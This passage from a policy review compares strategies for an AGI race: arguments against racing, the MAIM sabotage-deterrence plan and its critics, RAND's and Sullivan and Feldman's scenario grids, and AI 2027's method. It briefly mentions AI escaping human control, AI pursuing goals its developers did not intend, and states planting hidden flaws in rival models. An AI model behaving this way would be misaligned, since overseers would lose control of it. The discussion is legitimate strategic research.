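In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also begin by accepting their opponents' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that other countries are racing or probably will. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work.

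Supporters of racing often add that safety research needs more capable AI to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. Many safety tests are also useful only if a developer can stop when a model fails, and a race makes stopping harder. Solving alignment also would not prevent a war or stop a small group from seizing power.

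They then question whether the winner would dominate. A very advanced AI might defeat a country with today's systems, but not one whose AI was only slightly worse. Rivals could steal the leader's weights to stay close, or damage its data centers. An intelligence explosion might open a larger gap, but it would also raise the chance that no human controlled the result. In this argument, theft weakens the case for racing instead of making it more urgent, because a leader cannot get far enough ahead to dominate if rivals can steal its secrets.

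The paper shows the effect of each argument by changing the payoffs in a game between two countries.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

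Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers in the table matters. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The argument in the last row matters most because it alone gives that government a reason not to race, but it depends on both countries keeping their agreements.

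The paper gives two reasons to think such agreements are possible: Cold War rivals made them, and both sides would benefit from avoiding the risks of a race. It explicitly does not assess how likely they are. With the final payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three, compared with one in nine in the other paper. Both thresholds come from illustrative numbers, but they show that papers can agree on the type of game and still differ on how much trust a government needs before holding back.

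### Which variables each side uses

The table gives an interpretation of each work. Aschenbrenner's column covers only the chapter discussed above, and Amodei's covers the June 2026 essay.

| Variable | Aschenbrenner | Amodei | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Varied | Assumed: democracies can stay ahead | Varied, briefly | Varied |
| Takeoff speed | Assumed: fast | Assumed: fast | Assumed: very fast | Varied |
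| Offense–defense balance | Assumed: a large enough lead beats any defense | Varied, between biology and cyberattacks | Assumed: superintelligence beats nuclear deterrence | Varied, for cyberattacks |
| Number of near-peer developers | Varied, as theft could add rogue states | Assumed: several companies | Assumed: mainly two states | Assumed: two |
| Alignment difficulty | Assumed: solvable with extra time | Varied, as how strict the rules must be | Left open | Left open |
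| Security against theft | Varied | Assumed: companies can improve it | Varied | Varied |
| Verification | Assumed: too weak | Absent | Assumed: good enough | Assumed: feasible |
| Leader's intentions | Assumed: good, if the leader is American | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Legitimacy | Assumed: democracy provides it | Varied | Varied | Varied, briefly |
| Warning events | Assumed: both governments will notice | Varied | Assumed: states already understand | Varied, briefly |
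| Diffusion through the economy | Varied, briefly | Varied, as something policy can speed up | Varied, briefly | Varied |
| States outside the leading pair | Assumed: allies help and rogue states steal | Varied, as possible members | Assumed: Russia reacts like China | Mentioned only as possible partners |

The disagreement over verification affects these works' recommendations most. Aschenbrenner assumes that cheating on an agreement is too easy, so he recommends gaining a lead. His critics assume that states can detect cheating well enough, so they recommend an agreement. None of these works compares the best strategy under good verification with the best strategy under bad verification.

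### The best answer for defenders of racing

Defenders of racing can grant that a race is dangerous and still argue that the United States has no better choice. Both critical papers assume that American restraint would make Chinese restraint more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic. They saw no real race to AGI in July 2025 and feared that American racing could start one. But a government can face this problem without being certain of its rival's plans.

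Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. Building is then the safer choice, but the other dangers of racing could reverse this. If racing also brought a separate 15% risk of war or a coup, to invent a figure, the total risk would be about 24%. Restraint would then be safer, but only if the 20% estimate was right.

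This defense is more convincing if the lead comes from slowing the rival and protecting secrets rather than from hurrying. Chip controls and better security do not shorten the time available for safety research. They also leave the leader free to pause alone, or to give up part of its advantage in exchange for an agreement if verification improves. Amodei's plan is closer to this approach than Aschenbrenner's, although he also wants democracies to develop AI quickly.

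The risk of war remains, because a country that is falling behind may not care why it is behind. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's stated aim of military superiority gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry. The leader also has to use up its lead on safety, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause by the leader can tempt the follower to overtake. Amodei's mandatory tests would help American regulators see whether companies were being careful, but China would not have that information. It would have to decide how to respond to a growing American lead without knowing what the United States meant to do with it.

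## Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman gave as one reason not to race that a losing country might attack its rival's data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) bases a plan on that threat. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if the major powers can sabotage each other's AI projects, and all know it, none will dare to bid for dominance.

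"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and combines it with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, because threats work poorly against them. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and companies would guard their model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. To be competitive, a country would make more of its own chips, so that it depended less on Taiwan, and would adopt AI in its economy and armed forces.

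*Superintelligence Strategy* favors this combination over leaving developers alone, a global moratorium, or an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. It predicts that rivals would sabotage such a project because its data centers would be easy to find and many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

A state first has to notice a rival's bid for dominance. The main sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Spies have a good chance of seeing one coming, since the largest data centers are hard to hide and security at most AI companies is weak.

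The state then judges whether the project threatens it. A rival that builds superintelligence and controls it could dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control, the AI could endanger every country. The state therefore has a reason to act whether alignment is easy or hard.

Next, it chooses a response from an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a milder step gives the rival a chance to stop.

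The rival can foresee this, so it holds back. If deterrence works perfectly, nobody attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests a version of this arrangement may arise by default, with countries policing themselves to avoid provoking an attack.

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being hit first. But MAIM deters through preemption rather than retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

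A simple formula, which is not from the paper, shows how reliable sabotage must be. Let s be the chance that it stops the project, G the gain if the project succeeds, and L what the rival loses from sabotage beyond what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. If holding back is worth 0, a bid is worth (1 − s) × G − s × L. The rival therefore holds back if:

s ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

| Gain from success (G) | Extra loss from sabotage (L) | Reliability needed |
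|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 98% |
| 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

The last row corresponds to an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. They argue that a state that stops its AI program is about as badly off as one whose program is sabotaged by a rival, because either way it loses the program, so it may as well try to continue. The saboteur can change this by threatening something worse than the loss of the program, but that is much closer to threatening war.

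Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its AI project. The rival has to spend money on protecting the project instead of improving its AI, and it may choose safer methods if recursion provokes attacks. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that MAIM would slow a bid for dominance, which is more modest than the original claim that states would not make one.

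### What MAIM adds to lead size and takeoff speed

Bostrom's argument about dominance depends mainly on lead size and takeoff speed. MAIM also depends on how well states can observe rival projects, how vulnerable data centers are, how clear the red lines are, whether states can control escalation, and whether rogue actors can obtain dangerous AI. The strategy largely assumes that the first four are favorable, with sabotage relatively easy, intelligence agencies able to understand what they see, and governments responding rationally.

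Governments can also influence these values. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises them to explain their escalation ladders, put data centers far from cities, accept inspections and avoid hardening their AI projects against attack. Governments would therefore need to maintain MAIM even if it arose by itself.

Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to be secure against China, but *Superintelligence Strategy* gives priority to security levels 3 and 4, which are meant to stop terrorists and insiders, over level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. A comment defending the paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describes stealing weights as a kind of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two countries. But a state that steals a model also has to guard it. If its security is worse than the original developer's,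 terrorists will have an easier target, and the deterrence part of the strategy will have weakened the nonproliferation part.

### Three claims and two conclusions

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. The example has the United States in the lead, but the roles could be reversed.

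1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will then sabotage American AI development (about 60%).
3. The United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

If all three are true, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Delaney calls this conclusion "descriptive MAIM" and multiplies the estimates to give it a probability of about 25%. "Normative MAIM" is the separate conclusion that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, and that people should therefore try to bring it about.

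Delaney's 25% is the chance that Chinese attacks delay AI by at least six months and that the United States also gives in, though Delaney describes it as the chance of the delay alone. On these estimates, the chance of the delay is at least 42% (0.7 × 0.6), because the second claim counts as true only if Chinese attacks cause a delay of that length.

The first claim is doubtful if nuclear weapons would still protect China. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence might fail to disable them all, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. Influential people in China also seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks on it.

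On the second claim, China could hardly rely on an unenforceable American promise to respect its sovereignty, but it might fear retaliation or expect to catch up by copying. On the third, the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China could make backing down easier by offering to slow down too. American leaders might still think China was bluffing or refuse to look weak.

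Whether MAIM is desirable also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help with alignment, and how good a future shared with China would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future led by the United States is worth 100, a shared one 80, and a nuclear war or misaligned AI 0. If racing gives a 50% chance of aligned AI, its expected value is 50. If MAIM raises that chance to 80% but brings a 20% risk of war, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 80, or about 51, which is almost the same. MAIM would be far better than racing if racing gave only a 20% chance of aligned AI, and far worse if MAIM brought a 50% risk of war. The difficulty of alignment therefore strongly affects whether MAIM is desirable, although it hardly affects whether a state would sabotage its rival.

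### Seeing into rival projects

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers observation the weakest part of the plan and describes two ways it could fail. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack a project that did not exist. Or it might miss a new model design and attack too late.

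Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but watching them does not reveal better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold also thinks China can see more of American AI work than the United States can see of China's, because American companies have weak security and Chinese counterintelligence has fewer legal limits. If so, deterrence might restrain the United States more than China.

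*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that this is circular, because a state needs a credible threat to get inspections, but without inspections it cannot see violations and so cannot credibly threaten to punish them. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, but Abecassis thinks states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

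Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Whether this answer succeeds depends on Delaney's second claim. If China would attack anyway, agreed steps and better information should make the attack less dangerous. Otherwise, encouraging both sides to prepare for sabotage could create a new risk.

### Red lines and vague threats

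AI improves gradually, whereas a missile launch is a single event, so a country could move toward superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. A recursion is also an unclear threshold, because AI already does so much of the coding at AI companies that there may be no obvious day when AI-assisted research becomes fully autonomous.

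Hendrycks and Khoja say that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive such an attack would have to be. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival that it was going too far.

The example supports their point only in part. An attack that shut down the American power grid would be obvious, and the uncertainty would be about the response, whereas with AI a state might not know it had crossed a line at all. The example also counts against MAIM, and Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat in the 2018 US nuclear posture review as a reason to doubt it. If that threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter the cyberattacks on data centers that MAIM relies on.

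Wildeford and Delaney also object that a state might be unable to identify its attacker or strike back, and both abilities matter for nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to this objection. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it, and the saboteur acts first, so it does not need to survive an attack. Their answer does not help with visibility or red lines, which a preemptive strategy needs even more than a retaliatory one.

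### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet computer worm, designed to destroy Iranian nuclear equipment, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis observed, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. The sample was small, and the results partly reflect the game designers' beliefs.

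Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the RAND group's view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that far less would be enough because the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Delaney adds that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so, which might make the United States afraid to use them in its armed forces.

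A delay can still be valuable if the two countries use it to negotiate. But if the only aim is to stop a determined rival, the saboteur will have to keep attacking or attack harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better cybersecurity could then make war more likely, as Katzke and Futerman also argued.

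The RAND group mainly fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could always retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defense against a bid for total power, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand what is at stake. They may be right, but a country whose data centers were under attack would probably disagree.

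### If takeoff outruns detection

Sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes building superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a state needs two months to detect a recursion, one to decide what to do and one to act. It would have eight months to spare if the recursion lasted a year, but would be a month too late if it lasted three months. If takeoff took only days, the state might not notice until the end. A rival that already has superintelligence may also be able to block the attack.

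Abecassis says a recursion might happen too quickly to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years. If it is faster than that, MAIM could do more harm than good, because a state unsure of having time to respond later would have a reason to attack early on weak evidence. Each side would also know that the other had this reason.

Takeoff can also be too slow for MAIM. If the follower always stays close behind, the leader never becomes dominant, and nobody has a good reason to attack. MAIM fits best when takeoff is fast enough to create a dangerous gap but slow enough for rivals to respond. Delaney considers a takeoff of months to years plausible, so this case is realistic, but it is only one of several.

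Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both are easier to monitor than research, and a state would have much longer to react. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that earlier red lines could help if a red line at recursion turned out to be too late. However, states would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

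### If training is spread over many hidden sites

MAIM is easiest to enforce when training happens in a few large data centers. The table uses invented numbers for a project with ten sites, assuming that the saboteur's success or failure at each site is independent of the others.

| Sites | Chance of disabling each | Chance of stopping the project if half the sites are enough | Chance if every site must be disabled |
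|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – | 90% |
| 10, known | 90% | More than 99% | 35% |
| 10, hidden | 50% | 62% | 0.1% |

In the first row of the earlier table, sabotage had to be 80% reliable to deter a bid. Sabotage of ten known sites would still be that reliable if the project needed most of them to continue. It would not be if any one site could complete the project alone, or if the sites were hidden. Spreading out is therefore not enough to defeat MAIM. The project must also hide its sites or be able to continue with very few of them, which becomes easier as better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs.

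Delaney notes that dispersing and protecting data centers would be slow and expensive, and that China might catch up in the meantime. The comment defending the paper suggests that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data center while it was being built, and that countries could agree to keep their computing power in a few places. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI-assisted inspections will help once AI needs fewer chips, but Arnold objects that these tools did not yet exist and might arrive too late.

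### What the critics would do instead

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and make sure that neither fell far behind. They would also hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, so that nobody could gain much by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

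This advice is sound if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge through many small, uneven steps. In that case, no single advance would let one country disarm the other, and terrorism and accidents would be more urgent dangers. If takeoff is faster, dispersed and well-defended projects would be much harder to stop. Abecassis takes a fast takeoff seriously and would stop dangerous development earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, later proposed doing this by treaty. Mazarr and Abecassis both reject MAIM, partly because of their different views on takeoff speed.

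The table gives an interpretation of each work. The first column also draws on the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja.

| Variable | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Delaney | Mazarr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Assumed: a bid could open a large gap | Varied | Assumed: neither side falls far behind |
| Takeoff speed | Assumed: months to years | Varied | Assumed: gradual |
| Offense–defense balance | Varied by technology, but assumed to favor sabotage | Varied | Assumed: defense can prevent a decisive first strike |
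| Number of near-peer developers | Assumed: a few major powers | Assumed: two | Assumed: two |
| Alignment difficulty | Left open | Varied | Left open |
| Security against theft | Varied, by type of thief | Varied | Absent |
| Verification | Varied, from spying to inspections | Varied | Mentioned only as transparency |
| Leader's intentions | Assumed: rivals cannot trust them | Varied | Assumed: restraint can reassure rivals |
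| Legitimacy | Discussed only for sabotage | Discussed only for sabotage | Absent |
| Warning events | Assumed: states need none | Varied, as whether China sees the danger | Assumed: several, and soon |
| Diffusion through the economy | Varied, as something policy can speed up | Mentioned only | Assumed: slow and uneven |
| States outside the leading pair | Varied, as saboteurs or rogue actors | Varied, briefly | Mentioned only |

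All three works mostly treat each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney admits this is a poor description of the United States, where private companies make many of the important decisions. A Chinese threat can deter an American company only if the US government believes the threat and can make the company stop. Delaney expects the government to take more control if China starts sabotaging AI projects, but by then deterrence will have failed at least once.

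## Grids that sort possible futures by two or three questions

A government that cannot tell whether Mazarr or Abecassis is right about takeoff speed could plan for both cases. Some authors do this with a grid. They pick two or three questions, list a few possible answers to each, and describe the world that each combination of answers would produce.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, published a grid of possible futures in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Their article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions about which future is coming. Policy exercises at RAND offer some support for this. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover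 advantage recommended a more aggressive American response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

Sullivan and Feldman ask three either/or questions:

- Will AI become a superintelligence that can improve itself, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", reaching limits for a while and doing some tasks much better than others?
- Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate later?

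The table condenses their advice to the United States.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Mobilize, guard everything and seek mutual restraint |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down when safety requires it |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for attacks |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defenses |
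| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily and spread AI at home and abroad |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the global default |

World One is close to the future Aschenbrenner describes. The United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, and it would tighten chip export controls as far as it could enforce them. It might also propose that both countries limit development until safety work catches up, but Sullivan and Feldman expect distrust and poor verification to make such a deal fragile.

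World Two differs only in that China is not racing. The United States probably doesn't need a Manhattan Project there, and it can slow down without anyone else's agreement. The main difficulty is that other countries may not trust the United States with so much power.

In World Three, China is racing but copying is easy. Giving all the work to one national champion has little security value there, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. The government should spend more on defending computer networks and infrastructure and on preventing biological attacks. A deal with China would still be hard to enforce, but both countries would have more reason to want one, since terrorists could also get the technology.

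In World Seven, China is racing, copying is easy and AI has reached a plateau. Secrecy achieves little, so the United States might openly release safe versions of important systems to get other countries to build on them. Export controls, which the United States needs at full strength in World One, could even be harmful here. Changing an answer changes the advice, so the grid passes the test from RAND's planning method.

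### Ease of copying and a rival that may not be racing

Many of the earlier frameworks take the answers to the second and third questions as given. Aschenbrenner's strategy requires a lead that lasts once American laboratories are secure, and most of the race models include only developers who want to win.

Ease of copying is how quickly and cheaply a follower can reproduce a breakthrough. It differs from lead size, which measures the current gap between developers, not how long it will last. It is also broader than security against theft, because a company could protect its model weights perfectly and still lose ground through distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers. Copying was also central to Kokotajlo's correction and Gan's model, but Sullivan and Feldman turn it into a question that an official can ask without equations.

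Their question about China is more unusual. They ask whether Beijing mainly wants to spread existing AI, and builds an occasional large model to signal progress and spur the United States into spending on the frontier. If so, an American crash program would rest on a mistaken belief that China was racing to the frontier, and might cause China to start.

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ mainly in American policy. In one, the United States tightens export controls, disrupts distillation, and keeps its advantage in computing power. In the other, it does not act, and Chinese companies quickly exploit its inaction. This contrast is useful for arguing for export controls, but neither scenario helps a reader who doubts that China is trying to reach the frontier first.

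### RAND's grid of outcomes

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), also describes eight futures, combining two levels of centralization with four geopolitical outcomes.

| | United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
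| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The team revised its scenarios after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and chose futures for their impact rather than likelihood. Interviewees regularly named centralization as important, and governments can influence it, for example through export controls.

Centralization is the only strategic variable in this grid. A government can find out whether there are many developers and adjust its plans, but it has to choose a strategy before it knows who will gain power. So Pavel and colleagues give general advice, such as maintaining American research and strengthening alliances, rather than a plan for each world.

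Most of the other variables appear as details of the scenarios. The United States gains power in both the Coalition and New '90s futures, which are supposed to differ in centralization. But they also differ in other ways. AI favors attack in The New '90s and neither attack nor defense in the Coalition future. The United States depends on its allies to keep chips from its adversaries in the Coalition future, and is far more self-reliant in The New '90s. A reader comparing the two cannot tell which difference matters most.

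### Why takeoff and diffusion need separate questions

A grid's author also has to decide whether two similar questions are the same question. In their review of AI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about AGI to three "cruxes". The capability crux is whether current methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether developers need fundamentally new methods. The review counts takeoff speed and the speed of diffusion as two separate cruxes.

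Different obstacles slow takeoff and diffusion. Takeoff may be slow if AI research runs short of hardware, data or ideas. Diffusion also depends on regulation, legal liability, public opposition, and how long firms take to reorganize. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

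However, user numbers are a poor measure of economic effects. In a trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current tools are much better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason not to measure diffusion by asking users how much time they save.

The two questions also call for different evidence and policies. The most direct sign of takeoff is the share of AI research that AI itself does, and companies keep the best data on this private. Diffusion eventually appears in public statistics on productivity and jobs. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base safety measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous system can cause harm before many people use it. Labor policy can follow changes in the economy.

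Combining the questions of takeoff speed and diffusion speed can hide the case that worries some experts most, a fast takeoff with slow diffusion. Christiano's definition, which is based on economic growth, could classify that takeoff as slow, and a government watching the economy would have little warning.

Sullivan and Feldman combine capability and takeoff in their first question, since the superintelligence they describe can improve itself. They give diffusion no axis and treat it mainly as a policy. By diffusion they usually mean getting other countries to use American systems, and its importance varies from world to world.

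That may understate how much adoption at home matters. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favored the countries that were best at spreading a technology through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it. If the same is true of AI, the United States could keep its lead in frontier AI and still lose ground to China if China adopted AI faster.

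### How quickly a grid grows

Each either/or question doubles the number of worlds, so n questions produce 2ⁿ. Sullivan and Feldman want the US government to have a plan ready for each of their eight worlds. The last column is based on the illustrative assumption that a team needs one week to write each plan.

| Either/or questions | Worlds | Time to write every plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 weeks |
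| 6 | 64 | About 15 months |
| 12 | 4,096 | About 79 years |

Adding answers has a similar effect. Three questions with three answers each already give 27 worlds.

A framework can limit the number of futures by including some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) nests six questions about superintelligence in this way. Whether a global hegemon will emerge, for instance, comes up only if the takeoff is soft, meaning gradual. With two answers to each question, the tree has seven end points instead of 64. But the order of the questions also contains assumptions. The tree has no follow-up question for a hard takeoff, although the benevolence of whoever ended up in control would matter at least as much there as in a soft one.

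A framework can also describe only the combinations that people believe in. Sarma and colleagues set out two positions on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff. These make 12 combinations, but they summarize expert opinion in four. None of the four combines a need for new methods with a rapid takeoff, although Dafoe's formula allows for this if a single missing idea is holding AI back.

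### When one answer affects another

Sullivan and Feldman warn that the questions in a grid are not independent, though giving every combination its own cell makes it easy to treat them that way. For example, whether China races will depend partly on how fast the Chinese government thinks AI is improving and how hard it expects it will be to catch up.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 25% chance that superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard. If China is as likely to race as not, Worlds One and Two each have a 12.5% chance. But if fear of falling permanently behind makes China 80% likely to race in these circumstances, World One has a 20% chance and World Two only 5%. A government that treated the questions as independent would prepare too much for World Two, in which it can safely slow down alone.

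The answers can also change while a policy is in force. Sullivan and Feldman expect China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World Two into World One. American export controls can make catching up harder, but they may also change what China does. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, being denied chips is one of the pressures that might lead China to threaten Taiwan. A grid can include the worlds before and after such a change, but not the policy that led to it. Roussel and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their four worlds by using equations to work out whether each state races.

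### When two answers are too few

Sullivan and Feldman accept that each question could have intermediate answers, and they suggest that officials think in probabilities. Thinking in probabilities helps when officials don't know which answer is right, but it helps less when both are partly right. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that catching up is easy. But American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, according to another article in Foreign Affairs. So a Chinese developer might copy a model quickly but be unable to run it for nearly as many users as an American company could. It is unclear whether this case belongs in World One or World Three, which call for different policies.

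The reason for an answer can matter too. The World Three cell includes both the case where China is catching up because it has developed good alternatives to American chips and the case where it is relying on theft or distillation. Chip controls are essentially useless in the first case but can still delay China's progress in the second.

RAND's question about centralization has a similar problem. The AGI Coup scenario is in the row for one leading developer, but it involves a few companies that race each other and neglect safety as a result. A policy to prevent it would have to address competition, which the row's label suggests is absent.

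### Variables on and off the axes

The entries in the table are interpretations, and they cover the full text of each work as well as its axes.

| Variable | Sullivan and Feldman | Pavel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Varied, as how long a lead lasts | Varied, from parity to more than a year |
| Takeoff speed | Varied, as self-improvement or a plateau | Mostly left open |
| Offense–defense balance | Absent | Varied |
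| Number of near-peer developers | Varied, as whether China races | Varied |
| Alignment difficulty | Left open | Varied |
| Security against theft | Varied, as part of ease of copying | Varied |
| Verification | Assumed: difficult | Assumed: patchy |
| Leader's intentions | Assumed: good, though others may doubt them | Varied, as who or what leads |
| Legitimacy | Discussed only as trust in American leadership | Varied, briefly |
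| Warning events | Mentioned only as signals to track | Varied |
| Diffusion through the economy | Varied, as something policy can speed up | Varied |
| States outside the leading pair | Assumed: allies help and others are markets | Varied, as how much allies matter |

The RAND grid covers more of the twelve variables than Sullivan and Feldman's because each of its scenarios is a story with its own assumptions. Sullivan and Feldman's grid is more useful for choosing a policy, since a reader can change the answer to one question and see how that affects the advice.

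Their most important omission is alignment difficulty. They suggest waiting until superintelligence is clearly within reach to add a question about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous, but by then there might be little time left for safety work. Without that question, an official in World Two would learn that the United States can slow down, but not whether it needs three months or three years for safety work. If it needed three years, the official would also have to ask whether China would stay out of the race that long.

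## AI 2027 and AI 2040

A grid can show the world before and after a government acts, but a scenario also describes the steps in between. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has published two scenarios. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, forecasts what might well happen. *AI 2040*, from July 2026, proposes a plan for what should happen instead. Five people helped write both, so comparing them shows fairly clearly what must be added to a forecast to make it a plan.

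### How the team wrote AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. China's best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

Five supplements provided much of the reasoning.

| Supplement | What it contributed to the story |
|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power each side has (China has about 12% of the world's total in mid-2026) |
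| Timelines | When AI can do all the coding at an AI company (early 2027) |
| Takeoff | How long it then takes to reach superintelligence (less than a year) |
| AI goals | Why a trained AI might not want what its developers intended |
| Security | Whether China can steal a leading model (it can) |

The plot of *AI 2027* came from repeated drafting as well as these forecasts. The authors say they wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

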